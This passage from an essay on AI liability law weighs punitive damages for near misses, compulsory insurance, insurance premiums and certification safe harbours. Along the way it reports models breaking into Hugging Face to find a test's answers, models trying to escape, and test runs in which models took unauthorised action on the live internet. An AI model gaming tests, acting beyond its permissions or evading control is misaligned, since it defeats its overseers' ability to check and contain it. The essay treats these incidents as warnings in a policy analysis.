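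| Yearly chance of a near miss | Extra damages in each case |
|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | $4.5 billion |
| 1 in 20 | $18 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $90 billion |
| 1 in 500 | $450 billion |

In the last row, the developer can't pay the damages for the near miss either. Weil therefore proposes combining punitive damages with compulsory insurance, with more cover required for more dangerous models. Before releasing a model, a developer would have to persuade an insurer that the model was safe enough. Weil also wants courts or legislatures to make developers of dangerous models liable without proof of carelessness.

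### Whether courts can recognise a near miss

The Hugging Face break-in looks like a near miss. The models were only looking for the answers to a test and did little harm, but a more capable model with a more harmful goal might do far more damage in the same way. Many near misses will harm nobody outside the company, so no one will be able to sue. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that models had taken unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. Such results are useful warnings, but few would lead to a lawsuit.

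Courts would also have to distinguish real warnings from accidents that only look similar. A developer could block the particular trick a model had used without changing what made it try to escape. In the example, a measure that halved near misses but left the disaster just as likely would save the developer about $450 million a year. Weil anticipates this problem and would make the extra damages larger when the precautions that could have prevented the victim's injury would also have reduced the risk of disaster. That is the right test in principle, but expert witnesses would disagree about it in almost every case.

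They would also disagree about the probability. If the true chance of disaster in the example is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the right award falls from $18 billion to $1.8 billion. The award is even more sensitive to the estimate when the disaster is extinction. If each of 8 billion lives is valued at $10 million, a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing everyone is an expected loss of $80 billion a year. With one near miss every 20 years, each award would have to be $1.6 trillion. Defenders of Weil's approach can reply that ordinary liability in effect prices this risk at zero, which is certainly too low.

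American law is a more immediate obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the victim's compensation, and in the example they are 360 times as large. In 1993, however, the court was willing to consider the harm that a defendant's conduct might have caused, which gives Weil an argument. Lawmakers could replace punitive damages with a fee or fine for each near miss. That would avoid the limit on jury awards and would not require a victim, but an agency would have to make the same difficult estimates.

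### Whether insurers would offer the cover

Weil's $18 billion award is 360 times the largest limit available on a specialist policy. A law requiring that much private cover in 2027 would probably amount to a ban on new frontier models. California and New York also generally forbid insurance for punitive damages, so his plan to combine such damages with compulsory insurance would not work there unless the law changed.

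Insurers may refuse to cover a model for reasons that have little to do with how dangerous it is. They might fear the cost of defending thousands of weak claims, as they did with the swine flu vaccine, or they might lack the capital for a risk that they consider small. Supporters of compulsory cover can argue that a ban is the right result if no informed insurer will accept the risk, but this overlooks these other reasons for refusing.

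A law could instead start with what insurers can provide and raise the requirement over time. For example, developers might have to buy $500 million of cover from insurers they don't own, share a larger layer with one another, and pay the government a fee for cover above that. Without the ownership rule, a developer could meet the requirement with a captive, which is an insurer it owns. The first layer would be small compared with the losses from a catastrophe, but it would give outside insurers a reason to inspect the developer.

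### Whether a premium tells anyone anything

A high premium doesn't necessarily mean a high risk, because insurers charge extra when they are unsure of the odds. Suppose a developer pays $200,000 a year, before expenses, for $50 million of catastrophe cover. The insurer may think the chance of a total loss is 1 in 250, or it may think the chance is 1 in 1,000 and charge four times the expected loss to be safe, and the developer can't tell which from the price.

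Insurers may be unable to examine the model. Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model because of its hacking ability, and the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that such restrictions left insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". At present, a developer that dislikes an insurer's questions can go without cover. Compulsory insurance could help if the law also required developers to give underwriters access.

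Differences between developers' premiums would probably be more useful than the overall level of premiums. An insurer that can't tell whether the chance of a disaster is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000 may still have good reason to think that one developer's controls are better than another's. It could offer a discount for a specific improvement, such as keeping test systems off the internet. The Institute for Law & AI notes that insurers can also make safety standards a condition of cover and audit their customers. These measures don't require a precise probability, but someone still has to know which precautions work, and insurers have no past claims to learn from.

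### Protection for certified developers

Some legislators have proposed rewarding safety work by reducing liability. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have given developers a defence against lawsuits over injuries and property damage if a state-approved private organisation had certified the model. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in Congress that June, would protect developers from some lawsuits over errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products, if the developers publish certain technical documents.

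CSIS suggests a federal scheme based on the SAFETY Act of 2002, which limits lawsuits against companies whose anti-terrorism products the government has approved. Those companies must also carry insurance, so victims have some money to claim. A similar bargain for AI would make a developer's largest possible loss easier to estimate, and insurers might then offer more cover.

Legal protection would also lower premiums whether or not the certified models were safer, because fewer victims could win lawsuits. With a certification defence, a developer could save money by getting the certificate, rather than by reducing the danger as under Weil's plan. Certification could still improve safety if the certificate were hard to get. But under SB 813, private certifiers would have competed for developers' business, so they would have had the same reason to be lenient as evaluators whom developers choose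 themselves.
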